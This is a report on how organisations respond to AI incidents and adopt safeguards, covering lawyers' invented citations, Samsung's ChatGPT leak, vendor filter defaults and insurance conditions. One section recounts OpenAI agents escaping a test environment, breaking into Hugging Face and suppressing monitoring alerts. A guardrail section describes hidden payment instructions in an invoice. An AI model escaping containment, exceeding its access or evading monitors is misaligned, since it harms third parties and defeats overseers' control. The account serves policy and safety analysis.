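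Specialist legal research tools can also invent citations. UNC Law Library cites tests in which these tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Of the 34 lawyers' cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT, but six involved tools from Westlaw and three from Lexis, the two main commercial research services. In 2026, outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted citing nonexistent authorities in eight filings. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that the lawyer responsible had wrongly believed that the firm's AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked citations by default.

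### Why lawyers still don't check

Liu and colleagues document that lawyers' excuse to judges is lack of time. That might explain why a lawyer didn't read 15 decisions in full, but not why they skipped a fifteen-minute search. Even a short search doesn't seem worthwhile to a lawyer unless they suspect a fake.

Misplaced trust explains more of these filings, and better models may increase it. At GPT-3.5's error rate, a lawyer who looked up every citation would find a fake after checking about four on average. At the lowest rate Liu and colleagues measured, it would take about 81, and the lawyer may well have stopped checking by then. The same problem affects any human review of an AI system that is usually right, such as when an insurer's staff approve the system's rejections of claims.

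Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. This does not show that small firms are less careful, because small practices dominate the profession and would account for most cases even if every firm were equally careful. Small firms do have fewer colleagues to review a draft. But Clio notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in the country, has also submitted invented citations to court. And LoDuca, the second lawyer representing Mata, could have checked the citations in that case but did not.

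Many lawyers also seem to regard such incidents as other people's problem. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalls expecting in 2023 that the Mata story would "inoculate" lawyers, and calls that assumption naive. Even personal experience does not always help. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, one of them in four within 30 days, though some of those filings may have predated the first reprimand.

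Penalties vary too much to be a reliable deterrent. In March 2026, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who said ignorance was "no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course, and granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

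Most lawyers may have changed their habits after Mata, even with 2,334 recorded incidents. The database covers lawyers who failed to check their citations and leaves out any who read about the case and have opened every citation since. But it does show that one famous incident, followed by hundreds of similar ones, was not enough to make checking universal.

### Real cases, false claims

As wholly invented citations become easier to catch, errors may shift to forms that a quick search misses. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. Looking up the case name will not reveal these. It would be means-ends decoupling if a firm followed a rule to confirm that every case exists and still misled the court.

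In January 2026, opponents pointed out invented quotations in a Delaware lawyer's brief, and the lawyer admitted the next day to using AI without verifying the citations. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

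## Data leaks and agent break-ins

Hundreds of lawyers filed invented citations even after the first famous case, partly because each had to decide on their own to check. Company managers can respond faster because they can block a tool for all staff in an afternoon. Two AI incidents reached company boardrooms. In 2023 Samsung staff leaked confidential code through ChatGPT, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

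### Samsung's leak and the bans of 2023

Samsung's chip division began allowing ChatGPT on 11 March 2023. By the end of the month the Korean press had reported three leaks. Two employees had pasted in source code to get help with it, and a third had submitted the contents of an internal meeting and asked for minutes. The text was on OpenAI's servers, where Samsung could not easily delete it, and OpenAI could use conversations from the consumer version to train later models. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, then in early May banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks.

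Most of the best-known restrictions came before the leak.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| January | Amazon warns staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information |
| February | JPMorgan, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Verizon restrict ChatGPT |
| 11 March | Samsung's chip division allows ChatGPT |
| 30 March | Korean press reports the leaks |
| Early May | Samsung bans generative AI tools |
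| Mid-May | Apple restricts ChatGPT and similar tools |
| August | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise |

The banks had reason to worry about unapproved chat services even before the leak in Korea. In September 2022, American regulators had fined a group of financial firms about $1.8 billion because staff did business on apps such as WhatsApp and the firms kept no record of it. Apple did act after Samsung, but it was also developing its own AI tools and had always been secretive. The leak may have had more influence on smaller companies whose rules newspapers did not report, though there is no good evidence either way.

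Companies began allowing the tools again under business contracts. OpenAI had stopped training on data from its paid API by default on 1 March 2023, ten days before Samsung's chip division allowed ChatGPT, so the leak cannot have caused that change. With ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI made the same promise for the chatbot and gave administrators control over accounts. In 2024 JPMorgan began giving staff access to models from OpenAI through its own portal. Samsung introduced an in-house model in November 2023, and in 2025 its IT services affiliate agreed to sell ChatGPT Enterprise to Korean companies.

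For these companies, the ban was a stopgap until they had a version they could accept. A business contract stops the supplier from training on a customer's code, but the code still leaves the company. The contract also doesn't cover code that employees paste into personal accounts on their phones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped the contained environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and planned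 fixes, so most of the evidence on what OpenAI changed comes from OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until four days later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI therefore had a near miss about six weeks before the break-in, but made its largest changes only after another company had been harmed and the break-in had become public.

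OpenAI had also adopted a practice that might have prevented the break-in, but had not extended it to the tests in which the break-in began. It already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and these covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

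### What OpenAI changed

| Change | Position |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in part of the training of models meant for release | Completed by 18 August |
| Monitoring of training and tests in which models use tools | Required by August for GPT-5.6 Sol and more capable models |
| Monitoring of all internal uses involving tools | In place by 18 November |
| Stronger isolation of test environments | Partly in place in August, with many tasks still paused |
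| Outside assessors working inside OpenAI | Started in November |
| Structured safety documentation before each frontier training run continues | A goal in September, with the rules still being written |
| Revised safety framework | Promised in August |

The August entries come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the information on wider monitoring comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety documentation an "aspirational north star", so that documentation belongs with the plans.

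Monitoring is the clearest before-and-after change. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of how often they do this. That may change, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists monitoring among the things that METR and three other organisations will examine.

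OpenAI attributes its slowdown to both the break-in and its conclusion on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The immediate shutdown of risky tests in July clearly followed the break-in, but OpenAI might have introduced the strictest rules, which apply to Astra, anyway.

Requirements for release also became stricter. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes the stricter requirements as slowing the company's releases. A delayed product is better evidence of stricter requirements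 than a new policy, because the delay costs the company revenue. But the delay does not show that OpenAI would have released the same model before July, since the model might have failed the old standards too.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Fifteen American states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). California sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

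Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. Counting one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents would give $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting one per defendant for each of a million misled users would give $5 billion.

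By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. Neither the American nor the European proceedings have yet forced any change, though the prospect of them may have influenced what OpenAI did in the autumn.

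OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the break-in and proposes that governments require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. If a legislature agreed, an incident at one developer would lead to a legal requirement for thousands of deployers, including those that had never heard of the incident.

### Whether deployers became more cautious

Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that fear of rogue agents was leading companies to limit what agents may do. It cited a survey of 500 large companies by the IT firm Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research, in which almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

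These figures cannot show an effect of the break-in, because the survey came out "earlier this year" and may well predate July. Also, most of the executives quoted in the article work for companies that sell software, security or consulting. Companies were probably already cautious because of ordinary problems such as poor data and unreliable output. The caution is not universal either, since many organisations in the survey by EY and Oxford Economics would let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval.

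If a second round of the Infosys survey also covered 500 companies, it could reliably detect a fall from 12% to about 7%, but not a fall to 10%. Companies that sell agent software have better data, because they record which permissions each customer granted and when. If customers cut their agents' access within weeks of OpenAI's admission on 21 July, and did so mostly where agents could reach the internet, the break-in would be the likely cause.

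### Who responds to an incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm and near harm from AI, covers many more cases. Its founders modelled it on aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong so that every airline can learn from it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Editors had begun in 2023 to mark reports in which a developer or deployer publicly responded, and had marked 163 reports from 48 incidents.

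Only five of the 163 reports were official, proactive responses from a company responsible for the system. (One passage of the study gives "5 out of the 64", but its other figures fit 163.) Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. In the official responses, companies said they intended to learn but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. Most of the other marked reports contained statements that journalists or regulators had obtained from a company, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

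Incidents were less likely to have a marked response when a single known organisation had developed and deployed the system than when the developer and deployer were both unknown. The first group made up almost 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a marked response, while the second made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with a response. These shares work out to response rates of about 4% for the first group and 15% for the second.

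Most incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates in 2023, parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach pupils about AI misuse, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised because existing law offered the victims so little. An incident like this can change practice at organisations that had no part in it, but the change comes through legislation and takes years.

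Where large technology companies had harmed their own users, legal pressure seemed to matter. Authorities held the company to account in three of the seven such incidents that drew a response, partly under existing trading and data laws. Responses to the other four were mostly slight, such as a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. Harmed organisations may also get more attention than harmed individuals, though the evidence for this is a single pair of cases. Microsoft responded to the Tay incident with a blog post, but opened an official investigation within a month when it had harmed an organisation.

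The database is a poor measure of how often companies change, because its editors depend on English-language news, a small group of people submits many of the reports, and it misses fixes that companies make quietly. Despite these problems, it still shows that other organisations can learn very little from what companies publish. Hugging Face and OpenAI were exceptions, as both released technical reports within seven weeks of the break-in.

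### Why lessons travel poorly

Companies report few incidents. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched the records of 480 incidents from the same database for words that indicate monitoring, reporting and other safeguards. They found no sign of formal reporting in 82.9% of the cases serious enough to fall under the EU's reporting rule. Most of these incidents happened before the rule could apply to anyone, and many happened outside Europe, so the figure shows how little companies report when they have no legal duty to, not how many broke the law.

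According to Mumtaz and colleagues, internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the rest. Companies may detect a much larger share of all their incidents, because the ones they detect themselves may be less likely to become public. For example, suppose companies detect 600 of 1,000 incidents and outsiders detect the other 400. If 2% of the first group and half of the second become public, the public record will contain 12 incidents detected by companies and 200 detected by outsiders. Companies will then have detected 60% of all incidents but only about 6% of the public ones.

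The study also found that 87.5% of internally detected incidents at least partly met the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of this gap results from the method, because the researchers used how an incident was discovered as one of their signs of monitoring.

Outsiders can rarely tell how many incidents an AI developer keeps private, but OpenAI's own numbers give some indication. In September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. If he is right, the public knew of at most about a third of them, even though OpenAI is under unusual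 scrutiny. Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies and wants the companies to keep systematic records and independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents.

Definitions of an incident also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, though some kinds of deception by a model count without any harm. This definition helps explain how California could decide that the break-in at Hugging Face did not have to be reported. New York has since copied it, which makes reports easier to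 compare but leaves out the same near misses in both states.

Two authorities may record different things about the same incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft form concentrates on identifying the product and what went wrong. The OECD's proposed form covers in more detail how the organisation was using the system. A hospital that reads a report made on the Commission's form may learn which product failed, but not whether its own use of that product is just as risky.

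Admitting fault also carries legal risk. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) describes how Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. METR acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and redacting its report, though it stands by its conclusions.

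Secrecy carries legal risk too, since Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding details from his office. Whether the case leads to more or less disclosure will probably depend on which of these accusations succeeds. American aviation partly solves this problem by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses.

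### When an incident changes practice elsewhere

Managers have to believe that the same thing could happen to them. The best evidence for this condition comes from outside AI. Johnson found that a press release about one workplace's fine reduced violations at others in the same sector, especially those nearby. The evidence is weaker for AI. Staff at many companies used ChatGPT just as Samsung's did, but most of the known bans came before the leak. An organisation that uses agents only to sort invoices may see little resemblance between that work and a hacking test at OpenAI.

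It also helps if someone with power over the organisation demands a response. Johnson found improvements only where unions were strong, and Richards and colleagues found more substantial responses where regulators could use existing law. The workplace evidence is good, but the AI evidence is only a handful of cases.

Organisations seem to adopt a safety measure faster when management can make the change once for everybody. Samsung blocked ChatGPT within about five weeks of the press reports, whereas each lawyer has to check citations for every brief. OpenAI could pause its tests at once but needed months to extend monitoring to all internal uses of tools. The pattern fits all three cases, but no study has tested it. Organisations can also drop a measure as quickly as they adopted it.

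The condition that other organisations know what to copy is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI and Hugging Face published far more detail than companies usually do, but nobody has shown that another organisation changed its controls because of it. Anthropic's pause on releases in November does not show this either, because Anthropic had seen its own agents escape from test environments.

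A change made after an incident lasts only if it becomes part of someone's job or of a product. Organisations that launch rockets gradually lost what they had learned from failures, and the interview studies of AI developers suggest that formal roles kept fairness testing going after an incident had started it. This evidence is moderately strong, since it comes from observing organisations rather than from experiments. In Samsung's case, the lasting change was a different product with a different contract, which companies could buy even if they had forgotten the leak.

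## Guardrails supplied by vendors and demanded by customers

Companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise got protections they had not designed. Guardrails can spread this way, as a vendor's default, or because a supplier, customer or insurer makes them a condition of a contract. An organisation can then adopt them without copying a competitor or suffering an incident first.

Managers have reason to like guardrails that come built into a product. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Of these, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective control, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both. A new review committee would probably slow projects down, whereas a filter already running inside the product provides control without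 meetings.

### How a guardrail works

Suppose an insurer's chatbot can now look up policies and pay small claims. A customer writes that a pipe has burst and gives a bank account number. An input filter, usually a small AI model trained to recognise certain kinds of text, first scores the message for problems such as threats or attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the guardrails sold by Amazon's cloud business check a message against all the buyer's rules at once. If the message breaks one, the customer gets a preset reply and the main model never runs.

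If the message passes, the model drafts an answer or asks to use a tool, such as the payment system. Microsoft offers two further checkpoints for agents, one on what the agent sends to a tool and one on what the tool returns. The second matters because a repair invoice could contain hidden instructions to pay somebody else. The insurer can also restrict the agent's permissions, for instance by having the payment system reject anything above €500. Such limits should sit outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules", according to interviews with 154 executives summarised in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026).

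An output filter then checks the answer, and may block it or mask only the account number. A log lets staff find out what went wrong. According to AWS, buyers of Amazon's service have to switch the log on, and blocked content appears in it as plain text. The log can therefore store account numbers that the filter hid.

A guardrail can also stop working without anyone noticing. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in the data returned to the deployer's software (Microsoft). A deployer whose software doesn't check for that message will assume the filter is working.

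### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a deployer receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful. For that share to reach half, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a thousand.

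The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, just as it depends on how common sepsis is for sepsis alerts. If an internal invoicing tool receives ten harmful requests per million, the same filter will be right in about one alarm in a thousand. Agents face more false alarms per task because they pass through more checks. If an agent uses 20 tools in a task, with a check before and after each, and every check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the guardrail will interrupt about a third of harmless tasks.

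The filter may also add less protection than it seems to. If the model would refuse 90% of the harmful requests by itself, the filter prevents 95 harmful answers instead of 950, and still blocks 9,990 harmless requests. It may prevent even fewer, since wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter.

Deployers hear about false alarms from annoyed users, but nobody reports the harms that a filter prevented. One developer complained in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that Microsoft's filter had labelled a French sentence as sexual content when it told a chatbot to ask whether users preferred the formal or informal word for "you". French is one of eight languages in which Microsoft specifically trained and tested its main text filters, so errors may be more common in other languages.

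The obvious response is to loosen the filter. Suppose it now catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. False alarms fall from 9,990 to 999, but 200 harmful requests get through instead of 50. This can be sensible for, say, a charity that supports people in crisis and needs a chatbot that lets them mention self-harm. But a deployer that never measures how many harmful requests get through can base the choice only on complaints.

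A strict filter can also drive staff to tools with no filter. Pogorelec reports that a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to a private AI app and said that blocking access doesn't work.

Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) surveyed 95 people whose organisations had agents in live use and found that fewer than one in three were satisfied with their monitoring and guardrail tools. Cleanlab sells products that address this problem. The figure does not show whether false alarms or missed harms caused the dissatisfaction.

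To judge a filter, buyers also need to know how much harmful content it misses and how much harmless content it blocks. Amazon advertises in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) that its guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is a maximum and covers only harmful content, so buyers cannot use it to estimate how many ordinary customers the filter would block.

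### What vendors switch on

The large vendors disagree about how many guardrails to turn on by default. Google has loosened its defaults since an older page described filters that blocked anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models safe enough without them. If Google is right, a survey of active filters would show a safety practice declining even though users were no worse off.

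Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in blocks on severe harms that customers cannot disable. Anthropic's weapons classifiers are comparable, and they may occasionally block legitimate requests, according to the company's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. OpenAI also classifies customers' requests by risk.

| Vendor | On by default | Who can loosen or remove it |
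|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm at medium severity; also for jailbreaks and copied text or code | Buyers can change severity thresholds; only approved customers can switch the harm filters off |
| Google | Built-in blocks on severe harms such as child exploitation | Nobody |
| AWS | No Bedrock guardrail until the buyer sets one up | The buyer |
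| OpenAI | Risk checks, including for dangerous biology and chemistry | Approved life-science users can get a less restricted service |
| Anthropic | Classifiers for weapons of mass destruction and some hacking tasks | Verified organisations can get less blocking for security work |

Amazon Bedrock customers usually have some protection without a guardrail, because the models they rent are usually trained to refuse some requests. But customers have to choose and pay for each additional filter. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, chosen words, personal data and answers that the source documents don't support. OpenAI also leaves many safety measures to its customers. Its *Safety best practices* recommends using a free moderation tool, trying to break the product before launch, and having human review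 wherever possible.

The default filters mostly cover harms that would be scandalous in any product, which makes sense for a vendor with thousands of different customers. They do much less to catch errors specific to one deployer. For example, none of those in the table is designed to catch the insurer's chatbot telling a customer that the policy covers flood damage when it doesn't. Tools for comparing an answer with the policy wording exist, but the insurer has to set them up.

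### Whether buyers keep the defaults

None of these vendors seems to have published how many customers keep, loosen or switch off their filters, although they could count this from their own records. The best recent evidence on defaults in AI services concerns login keys. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which uses data from thousands of organisations that use its monitoring products, found that 97% of those using Microsoft's AI service had left its long-lived keys enabled, as they are by default. These keys work like passwords for software and are valuable to thieves because they stay valid for so long. Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's Bedrock used its equivalent keys. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the first figure covers keys that are available and the second covers keys in use. Still, it suggests that buyers keep defaults even when a default is less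 secure.

Research on logins also shows that a good default can spread a safety practice widely. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Twitter offered it as an option, and only 2.3% of active accounts used it in the second half of 2020. Google switched it on automatically for more than 150 million people in 2021 and reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half. Google chose which accounts to enrol, so other accounts may not see the same fall, but a voluntary campaign seems unlikely to have reached as many people in a year.

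AI filters will probably be less durable than login checks. Filters sometimes block harmless questions, which gives deployers a continuing reason to loosen them. Deployers have little reason to remove a login check, because users who enter the code still get into their accounts.

Optional controls spread more slowly, even when a company could apply them everywhere at once. Since April 2026, a company's central team has been able to impose one Amazon guardrail on all its accounts that individual departments cannot modify (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). Microsoft also lets customers set minimum guardrails across a subscription. Datadog's data show that few organisations used another central control. While 96% used Amazon's system for managing many accounts together, only 2.3% used its central policies to restrict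 outside access to data. Many more restricted access one storage area at a time instead, so they evidently cared about the risk.

A vendor could measure the effect of a default by switching a filter on for new customers from a certain date, then comparing customers who joined just before that date with those who joined just after. Google's change with Gemini 2.5 would be a poor test because the model and the filter changed at the same time.

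### Conditions set by suppliers

Some suppliers go further and require customers to adopt a practice. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives approved organisations and individuals more freedom to use its models for security work. In return, members of its Defense Access tier must adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication by 15 December 2026, and must stop using long-lived keys. Microsoft uses an incentive instead. It promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but may require them to keep the filter for copied code on.

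OpenAI's terms give deployers a reason to identify individual users. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and, usually after seven days, can cut off the whole organisation's access to GPT-5. If the deployer attaches an anonymous identifier to each user, OpenAI can block only the offender. The identifiers are optional, but a company whose product depends on the model takes a considerable risk by omitting them.

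This coercive pressure from suppliers may work better than much legal pressure because suppliers can often check compliance automatically. OpenAI can check whether a request carries an identifier, while New York City cannot see which employers use a hiring tool. But suppliers have published no evidence that these conditions reduce harm, and they will mostly choose conditions that protect themselves.

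### Questionnaires and ISO/IEC 42001

Large buyers often send vendors a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and many now add questions about AI, such as whether the vendor trains models on customer data, tests for bias or keeps logs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a standard AI questionnaire in 2025 so that vendors would not have to answer a different one for every buyer. Answering separate questionnaires from 200 business customers, at eight hours each, would take most of one employee's working year.

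A questionnaire mainly shows what the vendor is willing to state. There seems to be no reliable count of how many AI vendors receive one, and no study of whether good answers predict fewer incidents. The regression on German companies found no association between customer pressure and compliance efforts, which is a weak reason to doubt that questionnaires work. A buyer can get more from a questionnaire by asking for the test results and making the vendor's answers part of the contract.

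Certification adds an outside auditor. For ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, the auditor checks whether the organisation has a policy, has assigned clear responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Auditors read records and interview staff, so an audit is more likely than a questionnaire to uncover a rule that nobody follows.

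However, the standard applies to the management system and sets no maximum error rate for a model. A certified insurer could run a chatbot that gives wrong answers, provided the insurer has assessed the risk and documented its decision. The certificate may also cover only one product or department, so a buyer has to check its scope.

The standard's reach is uncertain. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among those certified early, but many of the companies that named the standard as an influence in McKinsey's trust survey may have borrowed ideas from it without paying for an audit. No study seems to have measured whether certified organisations have fewer AI incidents. The closest evidence comes from ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified American facilities reduced their air pollution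 more than others did. They tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner firms are more likely to seek certification, but no statistical correction can fully rule this out.

### Insurers' exclusions and conditions

Insurers can refuse to cover AI or attach conditions to the cover. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which supplies policy forms to many American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. An exclusion gives deployers a reason to be careful, because they must pay for their own accidents, but it doesn't require particular precautions or any check that deployers have taken them. A small firm may not notice the clause until it makes a claim.

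Conditions attached to insurance are more promising, at least in theory. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the product before insuring it. Such policies still appear to be rare, and it is too early to tell whether insured products cause less harm.

Cyber insurance offers a longer record. From about 2021, many insurers asked applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, and some refused cover to those that didn't. The answers were not always reliable. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer had claimed to use multi-factor authentication but used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that investigates only after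 a loss can punish a false answer but finds the missing control too late to prevent the attack.

Premium discounts alone may be too small to change a firm's behaviour. If a firm pays $20,000 a year for insurance and a proper evaluation programme costs $100,000, a 10% discount offsets only $2,000 of that. Insurers have more influence when they refuse cover, especially if the firm's customers require it to be insured. Insurers also have few AI losses to learn from, so they may demand practices that are easy to verify rather than those that prevent the most harm.

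### Many firms, one filter

The main objection to vendor defaults is that they spread a control without the understanding needed to run it. Microsoft's documentation, for example, could easily mislead a buyer by labelling the "Low" setting of its harm filters "Least restrictive", when that setting is the strictest because it flags content of low severity and above. In Microsoft's system, an agent's guardrail also replaces that of the underlying model, so a company could set up careful checks on the model, give the agent a guardrail without checks on tools, and wrongly assume that both guardrails applied. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives "off" as the default for recent models, but one of its examples still marks medium blocking as the default.

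Defaults also make many firms depend on the same few vendors. The automation company UiPath uses Microsoft's filter for its harmful-content guardrail, according to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026). Redpanda, a data software company, relies on Amazon's guardrails, so text goes to Amazon even when the customer runs the AI model on its own network. A deployer that buys from several suppliers could therefore still depend on a single filter.

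Firms that share a filter lose its protection at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a filter with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the filters fail independently, about ten firms are unprotected on a typical day. If all the firms share one filter, they are all unprotected on about one day in a hundred and all protected on the rest. The average number of unprotected firms is the same in both cases, but an attacker who finds a weakness in the shared filter can use it against every firm.

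Customers also have to accept a vendor's decisions about what to block. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model had a safeguard, invisible to users, against some work on developing frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reports that after criticism from researchers, Anthropic agreed to show users when the safeguard moved their request to a different model. Anthropic still decided which requests the safeguard applied to.

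Without a vendor's filter, most small deployers would have none. A ten-person firm cannot train a classifier or follow every new method of attack, but Amazon automatically updates the models behind its guardrails for all customers. Fixes to a shared filter therefore reach customers as quickly as its failures do. Dependence on one vendor may also become less of a problem. In 2026 Microsoft introduced the Agent Control Specification, a portable format for writing an agent's guardrails, with support from IBM and other companies. A common format would make it easier to move the rules to another vendor, though the new vendor's filter would still need testing.

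I find the reply convincing for common harms such as hate speech, where small firms would usually have no guardrails otherwise. It is much weaker for decisions that only the deployer can make, such as how large a payment an agent may approve. Microsoft itself advises in its agent setup instructions that guardrails should be tailored to each agent, "not applied as a single default". Both Microsoft and Amazon tell customers to test their filters. A small deployer could start by running the filter on 200 of its own past requests, including some it should block, and counting how many harmful requests it allows and how many harmless ones it blocks.
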